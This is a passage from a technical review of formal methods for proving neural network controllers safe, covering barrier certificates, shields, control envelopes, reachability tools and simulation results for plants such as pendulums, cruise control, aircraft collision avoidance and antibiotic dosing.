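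A proof can also treat time as continuous, but it must account for the controller holding its action between readings. If the controller in the first example updated a continuously, x would change at the rate −1.5x and always shrink, but the same rule is unsafe with one reading a second. Nešić and Loría describe the common practice of emulation, in which engineers design a controller in continuous time and then convert it for a digital computer. A safety proof for the continuous-time design does not by itself show that the converted controller is safe.

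*Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) includes the hold in its proof about a car that must reach a goal without passing it. The controller picks an acceleration, which the car holds for any length of time between T/2 and T. The proof covers every moment of that motion and shows that the speed stays between an upper limit for safety and a lower limit for progress, both of which depend on the car's position. Such proofs avoid Euler errors and gaps between readings, but someone has to find these limits for each plant.

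### Replacing the sine with a polynomial

Many tools that search for invariants can handle only polynomials, but the pendulum's equation contains a sine. Zhu and colleagues replace such expressions with Taylor expansions. The first two terms for the sine are x − x³/6, with x in radians. This gives 0.4997 instead of 0.5 at 30°, but 0.925 instead of 1 at 90°.

The error is on the dangerous side because a smaller sine means weaker gravity, which makes the pendulum in the proof easier to hold up than the one in the equation. For a rod 1 metre long, the polynomial understates gravity's angular acceleration by 0.003 radians per second squared at 30° and by 0.74 at 90°. An engineer can cover this error with a disturbance. The extra disturbance is negligible under the 30° limit, where the linear controller's threshold was 1.40. Under the 90° limit it is much larger, but still well below the threshold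 of 9.12.

Dividing the range of angles into more sectors reduces the approximation error but increases the computing time. For a vehicle that steers around an obstacle, Chaubey and colleagues approximated the sine and cosine by straight lines in each sector, with a certified error bound. Increasing the number of sectors from 4 to 16 reduced the largest error from 0.21 to at most 0.019. The share of sampled states that they could certify rose from 45.3 to 51.1 per cent, and the time needed rose from 6.1 to 32.8 minutes.

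The polynomials also treated −180° and 180° as different headings. In 38.66 per cent of 10,000 pairs of states that differed only in this way, the certificate included one state and excluded the other. Chaubey and colleagues had to add a condition that forced the polynomials to match at the two angles.

Their alternative removes the approximation by replacing the angle θ with two state variables, c = cos θ and s = sin θ. If the vehicle turns at a rate ω, then c changes at the rate −sω and s at the rate cω. Both rates are polynomials, and the condition c² + s² = 1 links the two variables. This method certified 55.9 per cent of the states in 5.9 minutes. For a simulated drone, it certified 56.0 per cent in 114 minutes, compared with 51.9 per cent in 170 minutes using 16 sectors. The better certificate also interfered less, and the vehicle reached its goal in all 500 runs, compared with 92 using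 sectors.

The substitution adds variables and works only if the derivatives of the new terms are also polynomials in the chosen variables. It also conflicts with Euler's method, because each Euler step multiplies c² + s² by 1 + ω²T². At 1 radian per second and 0.1 seconds per step, the sum grows from 1 to 2.7 in ten seconds, and the modelled vehicle ends up driving 1.64 times as fast as it should. Chaubey and colleagues therefore search for the certificate in continuous time and deal with the readings afterwards.

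### Rounding

A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits. In fixed-point arithmetic, the number of binary digits after the point is set in advance. With ten such digits, dropping the rest can introduce an error of almost 0.001 in a single operation, and a network performs thousands of operations. The problem is older than learned controllers. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) already accounts for both time steps and finite precision when it constructs a controller.

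Even a tiny rounding error can invalidate a proof. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, consider a robot at distance p from a wall that can only move towards the wall and chooses a new speed v at least once every T seconds. The rule "choose any v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p" is a control envelope, which gives all the actions that a safety proof permits in each state. In exact arithmetic, the rule is safe at every moment, including between readings. It would limit the earlier vehicle, 2 metres from its obstacle, to 4 metres per second.

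When p is 0, however, the only permitted speed is 0, and the smallest upward error causes a collision. Even if the robot brakes earlier, further errors can still carry it into the wall. If the robot can also reverse, it can choose a speed that remains safe after an error of up to δ. Teuber and colleagues prove that this envelope tolerates any δ up to half the maximum speed.

They define robustness as a game. One player chooses an action from the envelope, and the other chooses the errors and the behaviour of the environment. The envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. They prove two theorems that reduce this game to formulas in real arithmetic, which a program can decide:

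- An envelope is robust if, in every state of the invariant and for every sensor error, it offers an action that stays within the envelope after any output error.
- A network is safe for an unlimited time if the action it actually chooses always has this property.

Both theorems treat the physical motion as continuous and exact, which is appropriate because it is not computed on a chip. A failed check of the first condition does not prove that the envelope is fragile, because the check may fail at a state that the system never reaches.

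One of their controllers for the robot sets v = M − 100/(p + 10). With M = 10, the robot stops exactly at the wall, which leaves no room for error. With M = 9.5, a robot at the wall backs away at 0.5. They prove this version safe with T = 1 and sensor and output errors of up to 0.25 each. The margin is narrow. If p is 0 and the sensor reads 0.25, the controller sets v to −0.256, and the worst output error raises this to −0.006, so the robot barely moves away from the wall.

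Knowing the permitted error also lets engineers use a faster program. A 32-bit version of this controller has a rounding error of at most 0.0000054, far below the permitted 0.25, and takes 68 machine cycles. A version with at most 17 bits stays within the permitted error and takes 30 cycles.

Teuber and colleagues then applied the method to networks for cruise control and avoiding collisions between aircraft. A published envelope for cruise control was not robust because it allowed the car to rely on braking at exactly its maximum rate, so any error that weakened the braking could cause a crash. They revised the envelope and proved the new one safe.

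| Network | Verification with exact numbers | Verification with errors | Time to generate the fixed-point program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h |

Teuber and colleagues conclude that including errors adds no significant overhead. This describes three of the networks better than the first, which took more than four times as long to verify with errors included. Using shorter numbers also saved much less than it did for the robot, with a reduction of between 2 and 6 per cent in bits and almost no gain in speed.

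Networks that choose between a few fixed actions need a different kind of tolerance. If such a network brakes whenever a score is above 0, and the score is close to 0, a rounding error can switch the brakes on or off, however many digits the chip uses. The proof has to show that both actions are safe in every state where rounding could change the choice. For the cruise control network with three actions, Teuber and colleagues proved this for errors of up to 0.01.

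## Proofs about particular controllers

A safety proof for a neural network controller has to cover both the network, with its hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the plant that responds to its outputs. Few tools handle the two together well. Some researchers prove a simpler controller safe and use it to override the network. Others check the network and the plant separately, or check that the network outputs only actions allowed by an earlier proof. Still others verify the whole loop, but only for a limited number of steps.

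### A simple program that overrules the network

Zhu and colleagues search for a short program that chooses actions similar to the network's, without analysing the network's weights. This is how they found the pendulum program −12.05η − 5.87ω. The search starts with all coefficients at 0 and tries small random changes. It runs each changed program in the simulated plant, then moves the coefficients in the direction that brings the program's actions closer to the network's. A large penalty for unsafe states makes a safe program likely but not certain, so the program still needs a proof.

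The proof consists of a barrier certificate, a function E that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s;
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) for every transition from s to s′.

Every trajectory starts with E ≤ 0, and E never increases, so no trajectory can reach an unsafe state, where E is positive. The states with E ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant.

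The third condition is stricter than an invariant needs. It would be enough for E(s′) to be at most 0 whenever E(s) is. E could then rise from −50 to −10, or change in any way where it is already positive. If E could be any function, the stricter condition would not exclude any invariants, because a function that is −1 inside an invariant and 1 outside it never increases. But Zhu and colleagues look for a polynomial, which cannot jump like this, so the condition rules out some polynomials that describe valid invariants.

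In return, the search becomes much easier. If two functions meet the three conditions, so does their average, because the average of two changes that are at most 0 is also at most 0. Averaging can break the weaker condition. Suppose that over one transition, function A goes from 1 to 5 and function B goes from −3 to −1. Both meet the weaker condition, A because it was already positive before the transition. Their average goes from −1 to 2, which violates it. A set of solutions that contains all such averages is convex, and efficient solvers exist for convex problems.

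The user chooses the polynomial's maximum degree, and the solver searches for the coefficients. To show that a polynomial is never negative, the solver writes it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it cannot be negative. If the search fails, the program may still be safe, and a certificate of a higher degree or a different form might prove it.

The computation required grows quickly with the degree. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients for the pendulum, which has two variables, but 4,845 for a platoon of eight cars, which has 16. At degree 8, the platoon's polynomial has 735,471 coefficients. Zhu and colleagues found no invariant of degree 2 for the pendulum within two hours, but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For the platoon, the search took 173 seconds at degree 2 and 540 seconds at degree 4, and found no invariant at degree 8 within two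 hours.

### The Duffing oscillator

A Duffing oscillator behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Let x be the position, y the velocity and a the controller's action:

- rate of change of x = y
- rate of change of y = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The initial states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if either variable is beyond ±5. Zhu and colleagues look for a linear program and a certificate of degree 4.

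Their tool picks an initial state at random, here (−0.46, −0.36), and tries to prove a program safe for the whole initial set. Each time the proof fails, it halves the region around that state and tries again. For part of the initial set, it succeeded with the program

a = 0.39x − 1.41y

and the barrier function

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680.

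The positive coefficient 0.39 pushes the mass outwards, but this does no harm because the spring pulls back more strongly at every position.

One step is easy to check by hand. At (1, 0), every term that contains y is zero, so E₁ = 20.9 + 29.6 + 25.2 − 680 = −604.3. The program's action is 0.39, so the velocity changes at the rate −1 − 1 + 0.39 = −1.61. After 0.01 seconds the state is (1, −0.0161) and E₁ is about −605.3, a decrease of about 1, as the third condition requires. The solver has to prove that this condition holds for every state at once.

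The first invariant does not contain the initial state (2.249, 2), where E₁ is about 1,129. The tool therefore repeated the search from that state and found a second program, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, with

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.

At (2.249, 2), E₂ is about −164. The combined controller uses the first program where E₁ ≤ 0 and the second where E₁ > 0 and E₂ ≤ 0. Each program keeps the state inside its own region, so the union of the two regions is an inductive invariant. Neither region alone contains the initial set, because the two corners with x = −2.5 lie only in the first region and the two with x = 2.5 lie only in the second.

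The published coefficients seem to be rounded, so checking the proof requires the unrounded polynomial. As printed, E₁ is −17,160 at (0, −40), but it should be positive there because that state is unsafe. A y⁴ term with a coefficient of 0.04 would make it positive, and would disappear when rounded to one decimal place.

### From the program to the network

The proof covers the oscillator only when the two linear programs control it. The network chooses other actions, and E₁ may rise on the resulting transitions. In the corner (−2.5, −2), for example, E₁ is −1.22, and the program's action of 1.845 lowers it to −13.7 in one step. If a network chose −20 instead, E₁ would rise to 17. The next state, about (−2.52, −2.01), would still be far from the limits of ±5, and the network might well recover from it, but the proof doesn't show that it would.

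Zhu and colleagues deal with this by using the program and its invariant as a shield. The shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to, and substitutes the program's action if that state is outside the invariant. Either way, the step ends inside the invariant, so the shielded network is provably safe, although the network alone is not. How often the shield intervenes has to be estimated by simulation.

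The guarantee depends on the model's predictions, so the model must be correct while the plant is running. If the specification includes a disturbance, the shield must also check every next state the disturbance allows.

Because the proof does not use the network's weights, the size of the network hardly matters. Zhu and colleagues shielded networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, and they handled plants with up to 18 variables. Finding the programs and invariants took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes for each of their 15 plants.

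### Proving inductiveness with the network in the loop

Zhou and Tripakis prove a property of the closed loop formed by the network and the plant, without replacing the network or adding a shield. The user supplies a candidate invariant, and their algorithm checks whether any transition leaves it. This check is difficult because verifiers built for neural networks can't handle the plant, and general-purpose solvers, which can, scale poorly with the size of the network.

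A condition called a bridge, which relates states to actions, connects the network verifier's proof to the solver's. The network verifier shows that every state in the candidate invariant, paired with the network's output for that state, satisfies the bridge. The solver then shows that whenever a state and an action satisfy the bridge, the next state is in the candidate. Together, these two results prove that the candidate is inductive.

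The test plant is a point that moves through a two-dimensional maze. The network reads the position (x, y) and returns a and b, and the next position is (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The point starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. Its x must stay between 0.22 and 0.98, and its y between 0.54 and 0.98. The candidate is a slightly smaller box, with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95.

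The algorithm first treats this box as a single piece. If the network verifier finds that a lies between −1 and 1 throughout the box, the solver must allow for a = 1 at x = 0.95, which would move x to 1.05, outside the box. The network may never output 1 there, but a single bound for the whole box is too coarse to prove this. The algorithm therefore cuts the box in half along each axis and bounds a separately on each of the four pieces. If a now lies between −1 and −0.1 wherever x is at least 0.6, the next x from those pieces is between 0.5 and 0.94, which is inside the box.

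The bridge is the resulting list of pieces, each with its own bounds on the outputs. The algorithm stops when every piece passes, or when it finds a piece from which every state leaves the box, since the candidate is then not inductive. In principle it could keep cutting forever, but this never happened in the tests.

Zhou and Tripakis compared the method with giving the solver the whole formula at once. The times below are for two-layer networks and a deterministic plant.

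| Neurons per layer | Whole formula | With a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s |
| 64 | over an hour | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 | over an hour | 1.9 s |

In a second version, a disturbance shortens each move by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. Checking the largest network took 5.2 seconds and 102 cuts, while the solver alone already ran out of time at 56 neurons per layer.

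The algorithm proved the candidate inductive for 17 of the 18 networks. For the other, which had 128 neurons per layer, it proved that the candidate was not inductive. That network may still be safe, because the point may never reach the states from which it would leave the box.

Cutting boxes takes little computation here because the maze has only two variables. With 12 variables, halving a box along every axis would produce 4,096 pieces in the first round. Someone also has to propose a candidate, which was easy here because a simple box was enough.

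### Control envelopes

A controller is safe if it always stays within a proven control envelope, such as the robot's speed rule Tv ≤ p. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this fact to verify neural networks. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from an envelope proved safe in differential dynamic logic and derives a condition on the network alone, which requires the network to choose a permitted action in every state of the envelope's invariant. If the network meets this condition, the closed loop is safe for an unlimited time, including between readings.

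A simplified version of their cruise control example illustrates such a condition. A car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The gap between them is p metres and shrinks at v metres per second. The following car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and chooses a new acceleration every second. It can avoid a crash as long as p > v²/10, so this is the invariant, and the envelope permits every acceleration that keeps it true one second later.

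Suppose the gap is 22 metres and the car is closing at 10 metres per second. If it keeps its speed for a second, 12 metres remain and it needs 10 metres to stop. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, 11 metres remain and it needs 14.4. The envelope limits acceleration in this state to about 0.78 metres per second squared. The network's output must stay within the corresponding limit for every gap and closing speed in the invariant.

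This condition contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight-line bounds and divides the inputs into regions. An existing verifier then checks a linear condition on each region. If it reports a possible violation, the straight-line bounds may be the cause rather than the network, so Mosaic checks the original condition exactly. This is feasible because a ReLU network is linear on any region where no neuron switches between passing on its sum and returning 0, so the exact check involves only the network's few inputs. With this check, Mosaic finds a violation whenever there is one.

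### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Teuber and colleagues applied the two methods to networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They took the envelope and its invariant from earlier work on the same family of systems. The previous advisory determines which network is used. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and chooses among nine advisories. The specification covered intruders in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft would meet.

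Two of the eight networks were proved safe, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took less than 25 minutes. For "do not climb", the straight-line bounds alone were too loose, so the proof needed the exact check. These are also the two aircraft networks that later passed verification when rounding errors were taken into account.

The other six networks failed. For each one, Mosaic found between 5,259 and 49,428 input regions where the network left the envelope. Finding the first region took 2 to 83 minutes per network, and listing them all took 3.7 to 5.5 hours. Leaving an envelope does not always lead to a collision, so Teuber and colleagues also traced concrete encounters. In one, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network reversed it to a descent at that rate, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

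The two successful proofs leave out "clear of conflict", the advisory that no action is needed. They also assume that the intruder is in level flight. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for both networks.

Another of their cases shows why a controller that seems to work can still be worth verifying. They trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in wind, and it performed very well on average. Verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

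The aircraft networks, with 270 neurons each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues verified. The worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, though the actual times were far shorter. The method also requires an envelope that someone has already found and proved.

### Antibiotic doses

Vancomycert follows the same plan with different tools and does not use differential dynamic logic. Its designers, Sirman and colleagues, prove the part about the patient in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and verify the network with a tool called Marabou.

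The specification models the body as a single volume V. Each dose D enters the blood at a rate kₐ and leaves it at a rate kₑ, so after t hours it contributes a concentration of

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

This peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). For example, if kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the peak comes after 2.6 hours, at 0.77·D/50. If the toxic limit is 20 milligrams per litre and the blood already contains 12, a dose is safe up to about 517 milligrams.

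The check on the network requires every dose to stay within this allowance. The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Doses are 12 hours apart, so every earlier dose is past its peak when the next one arrives. From then on, the drug remaining from earlier doses can only decline and the new dose can add at most its own peak, so the total stays below the limit until the following dose.

The network has five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Marabou checks it for all input values within a clinical range. This check uses fixed numbers for the patient's kₐ, kₑ and V, so a patient with different values needs a new check. The proof in Rocq holds for any values of these three parameters.

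Rocq takes Marabou's result as an axiom without rechecking it, so an error in Marabou, or in the software that connects the two, could invalidate the conclusion. At the toxic limit the only safe dose is 0, but the network always returns a positive number. Sirman and colleagues therefore require the network's output to be below a small threshold when the concentration is within 1 per cent of the limit, and they count that output as 0. The proof also assumes that the pump treats these outputs as 0.

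The theorem also bounds only the total drug from the controller's own doses. It leaves out drug already in the blood, even though treatment may begin with any concentration up to the limit. This gap looks repairable, because the check on the network uses the concentration the network reads, whatever its source, and the drug present at the start can only decline. A more serious limitation is that the patient model assumes oral doses, whereas hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for most severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

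### Following every state for a fixed time

Reachability tools enclose the states the loop could be in at each step and check that no enclosure touches the unsafe set. They do this without an invariant or an envelope. They can also use the same enclosures to show that the loop reaches a goal in time.

The computed sets are usually too large, for two main reasons. The first is that tools often discard the dependence between variables. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the controller returns a = −x, so the next state, x + a, is always 0. A tool that stores only the ranges of x and a computes that the next state lies between −2 and 2. The second is that a tool may be unable to represent the exact shape of a set. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45° and the tool encloses the result in an upright square, the area doubles. After ten such steps, the area is about a thousand times too large.

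ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, has a category for plants with neural network controllers. *Closing the Loop* compares six tools, including its own, CLIPPER, on the 12 specifications from the 2025 edition. It converts the plants to discrete time with Euler's method, so its results differ from the competition's and don't cover the motion between readings. CLIPPER tracks dependence across steps. If a set is too large, CLIPPER can split the range of a state variable at any step, or handle the cases where a neuron is on and off separately.

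Eight of the specifications appear to be true. The table shows how long the three tools that solved the most specifications took to prove these eight.

| Plant | Variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 10.0 s |
| Rotating-mass oscillator | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 6.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | failed |
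| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | failed | 20.0 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | failed |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | failed |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | failed | failed | failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | failed | failed | failed |

CORA was faster on the unicycle and on navigation, probably because these vehicles turn and CORA's sets can rotate with them, whereas CLIPPER encloses its sets in axis-aligned boxes. CORA's sets seem to need much more computation as the number of variables grows, and CORA also failed on a 12-variable aeroplane, for which CLIPPER computed 20 steps in 14.6 seconds. No tool could prove the specifications for the quadrotor and spacecraft docking. The docking problem has only four variables, so the difficulty of a specification does not depend only on the number of variables.

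The specifications cover at most 50 steps, or five seconds at a tenth of a second per step. That may be enough for a docking manoeuvre but not for cruise control. The excess in the sets accumulates over longer runs.

Some tools can also work backwards from the unsafe set. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) distinguish states that may lead to a given set from states that must lead to it, which can differ when there is a disturbance. Suppose a gust can move a car from its present position to anywhere between 1 and 3 metres from the centre line. If the unsafe set begins at 2.5 metres, the car may reach it in one step, so a safety proof has to exclude this position. If the goal is to be within 2 metres, the car may reach it but isn't certain to, so the position doesn't guarantee success. A tool must therefore overestimate the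 states that may lead to danger and underestimate those that must lead to the goal. Akinwande and colleagues combine these backward sets with the usual forward ones and report that this improves on forward analysis alone.

### Learned certificates

A neural network can also serve as the certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A program trains a network to meet conditions like those for a barrier certificate on a sample of states. A solver that is given the full model then looks for any state, sampled or not, that violates them. If it finds one, the program can add that state to the sample, and training continues. If it proves that there are none, the certificate is valid.

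The training needs no justification, because the solver checks the resulting certificate. Training also doesn't require a convex problem, so a learned certificate can use the weaker condition that once the function is below a threshold, it stays below it. But the solver's check becomes slow for large certificates. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues found that for continuous-time plants, researchers had verified learned certificates only with simple linear controllers.

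The check is much easier for monotone systems, which Alavi and colleagues study. In these systems, raising any state variable or disturbance never lowers any variable at the next step. Simple traffic models are monotone because more cars on the roads now never means fewer a minute later. Raising a variable must also never make an unsafe state safe, as when "unsafe" means more than 100 cars on some road. If the certificate also increases with every variable, its largest value on a cell is at the cell's top corner. One simulated step from 20 cars on every road, with the disturbance at its maximum, then covers all states with 10 to 20 cars on each road.

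This method has been used to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. It requires a simulator of the system but not the system's equations. However, the proof assumes that the system is monotone, which the simulations do not establish. Plants that are not monotone can be embedded in larger monotone ones. The reported sizes are for the plant, so they do not indicate how large a neural controller the method could handle.

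### Comparing the methods

All of these proofs depend on the model of the plant. The table lists what else they depend on, with the largest examples from the studies above.

| Method | Horizon | Plant | Controller network | What else must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield (Zhu and colleagues) | unlimited | 18 variables | 2,100 neurons, not analysed | the solver, and the shield's predictions at runtime |
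| Bridge (Zhou and Tripakis) | unlimited | 2 variables | 2,048 neurons | the solver and the network verifier |
| Envelope (Teuber and colleagues) | unlimited, continuous time | 3 varying inputs | 270 neurons | the proof checker, the network verifier and the exact solver |
| Dosing proof (Sirman and colleagues) | unlimited, continuous time | 1 concentration | 192 neurons | Rocq, Marabou and the link between them |
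| Reachability (*Closing the Loop*) | 50 steps | 6 variables proved, 12 computed | varies by benchmark | the reachability tool |
| Learned certificate (Alavi and colleagues) | unlimited | 13,659 variables | not applicable | the simulator and monotonicity |

The proofs can't be ranked by network size because the tasks differ so much. The maze controller has more than seven times as many neurons as an aircraft network, but its plant is far simpler. Reachability tools can also handle large networks if the plant is simple. In Zhou and Tripakis's tests, one such tool analyzed the largest maze controller over 50 steps in a few seconds.

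A more useful difference between the methods is what the engineer must have before starting. Reachability needs only the specification, so it is the natural choice for a task that ends after a few seconds. If the task has no fixed end and the engineer has a proven envelope, they can check the network against it and run the network without a shield. If they have neither an envelope nor a good guess at an invariant, a shield is often the easiest to obtain, because the tool searches for both the program and its invariant. The engineer must then keep the shield running for as long as the controller is in use.

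## Simulation experiments

Researchers run a shielded controller in a simulator to measure how often the shield overrules the network and how much computing time the shield needs, because the safety proof covers neither. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2019 for all 15 of their plants, with 1,000 simulations per plant. Each simulation covered 50 seconds in 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, so each network made five million decisions.

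### Fifteen shielded networks

Zhu and colleagues also ran each network without its shield and counted its safety failures. Seven networks never failed, and their shields never intervened. These networks controlled the simpler plants, such as a DC motor and the cooling system of a data centre. A thousand runs without a failure imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent for runs that start in the same way. The other eight networks each failed at least a few times.

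| Plant | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions by shield | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% |
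| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

The shields prevented all of these failures, but some intervened far more often than others. The pendulum's shield acted about once for every failure of the unshielded network, so a single correction was apparently enough in most cases. The oscillator's shield acted about 250 times per failure and overrode 1.9 per cent of all decisions. That plant combines a two-variable oscillator with a 16-variable filter, and its network often kept the state near the edge of the unsafe set.

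Zhu and colleagues examined the high intervention counts and found that, in the eight-car platoon, the network often chose another unsafe action immediately after a correction. The shield had to act several times in a row before the cars reached a state that the network could handle. Every intervention in the platoon was necessary, but only 74 per cent of those in the oscillator were, so the oscillator's shield overruled about 24,000 harmless actions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the search for the shield's program, which penalised unsafe states so heavily that the program became more cautious and less similar to the network.

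A shield takes computing time even if it never intervenes, because it has to predict the next state and evaluate a polynomial at every step. The shield for a suspension system increased the running time by 8.71 per cent without intervening once. The paper's introduction describes the overhead as "less than a few percent", which somewhat understates the median of 5.2 per cent over the 15 plants.

An engineer could avoid this overhead by discarding the network and running only the proven program, but in the simulations the shielded network brought every plant to a steady state faster than the program did. The pole on the cart took 681 steps on average to settle with the shielded network and 1,913 with the program. For the self-driving car, the figures were 146 and 514. Zhu and colleagues don't report how quickly the unshielded networks settled, so the results don't show how much the shield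 slowed settling in the eight plants where it intervened.

### Stricter limits and more flexible invariants

The pendulum's results depend heavily on its unsafe set. Under the original limits of 90° and 90° per second, the shield never interrupted the network. Under limits of 30° and 30° per second, the unshielded pendulum entered the unsafe set 41 times in 1,000 runs. The new shield prevented all 41 violations by overruling 414 of the five million decisions, or 0.008 per cent.

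The shield for the 23° limit intervened only 65 times, although that limit is stricter, possibly because this shield combined three programs, each with its own invariant. Together, the invariants may have covered more of the safe states, leaving the network more freedom. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The experiments tested the effect of an invariant's polynomial degree. A polynomial of higher degree can follow the boundary of the safe states more closely, so the shield needs to intervene less often. But the polynomial also has more terms to evaluate at every step.

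| Plant | Degree | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| Eight-car platoon | 4 | 37,990 | 9.19% |

Raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 was worthwhile for the pendulum, where it removed a quarter of the interventions and added about one percentage point of running time. For the car, it removed only 4 per cent of the interventions and almost quadrupled the overhead. The number of variables explains much of the difference in overhead. The polynomial grows from 15 terms to 45 with the pendulum's two variables, and from 70 to 495 with the car's four.

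The intervention counts in this experiment are far higher than in the main one, which also used degree 4. The pendulum's count is 40,542, compared with 65 in the main experiment, and the car's is 128,851, compared with 236. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison between degrees may still be sound, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say how often a shield of this kind would intervene in practice.

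### A new plant with a new specification

Zhu and colleagues also tested their largest networks, each of which took at least 1,500 seconds to train, after changing the plant or its surroundings. They kept each network as it was and computed a new shield.

| Change | Failures without shield | Interventions by new shield | Time to find new shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on the cart 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 s |
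| Pendulum 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 s |
| Pendulum 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 s |
| Obstacle added for the self-driving car | 203 | 108,320 | 392 s |

The new shields again prevented every failure, and finding a shield took much less time than training a network. The car's network had never learned to avoid the obstacle, so its shield overruled 2.2 per cent of its decisions. Retraining would take longer but might produce a network that needs fewer corrections. The results do not isolate the effect of each change, because Zhu and colleagues do not list the larger networks' failures in the original environments.

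In all four tests, someone rewrote the specification before the simulation began. The tool was told that the pendulum was 0.3 kg heavier and searched for a program that could hold the heavier rod. The tests therefore measure how quickly engineers can respond to a known change, not what happens when a plant changes and nobody notices.

An unnoticed change makes a shield's prediction of the next state wrong, and the shield's backup program may no longer work. The linear program from the earlier hand calculation kept a 1 kg rod within 23°, but let a 1.3 kg rod lean to about 33°. If a shield enforcing the 30° limit used that program as its backup, the shield could itself take the heavier rod past the limit.

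### When the shield is out of date

In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) test the effect of changing the plant but not the shield. Their plant is a simple vehicle that must reach a goal among ten circular obstacles. The network chooses a driving or braking force and a rate of turn. At the start of each run, the simulator places the vehicle, goal and obstacles at random.

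The shield requires the vehicle's distance from each obstacle to exceed its braking distance,

m·v²/(2F),

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. If the network's action would violate this requirement or approach its limit too quickly, the shield substitutes the closest action that does not.

Stolz and colleagues trained the networks and set up the shield for a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, which give a braking distance of 1 at a speed of 2. If worn brakes provide a force of only 1, the vehicle needs a distance of 2 to stop, but the old shield still lets it come within 1 of an obstacle at that speed. Even at full braking, it then hits the obstacle at a speed of about 1.4. Extra mass has a similar effect, since a vehicle with a mass of 1.6 and the original brakes needs a distance of 1.6 to stop.

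The experiment varied the maximum braking force and the maximum accelerating force from 0.5 to 3.5, and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6. For each setting, Stolz and colleagues ran five networks for 100 episodes each, under four conditions:

- with the old shield;
- with a shield updated to the new values;
- with the updated shield and a network fine-tuned for another 200,000 training steps;
- with the updated shield and a network retrained from scratch for two million steps.

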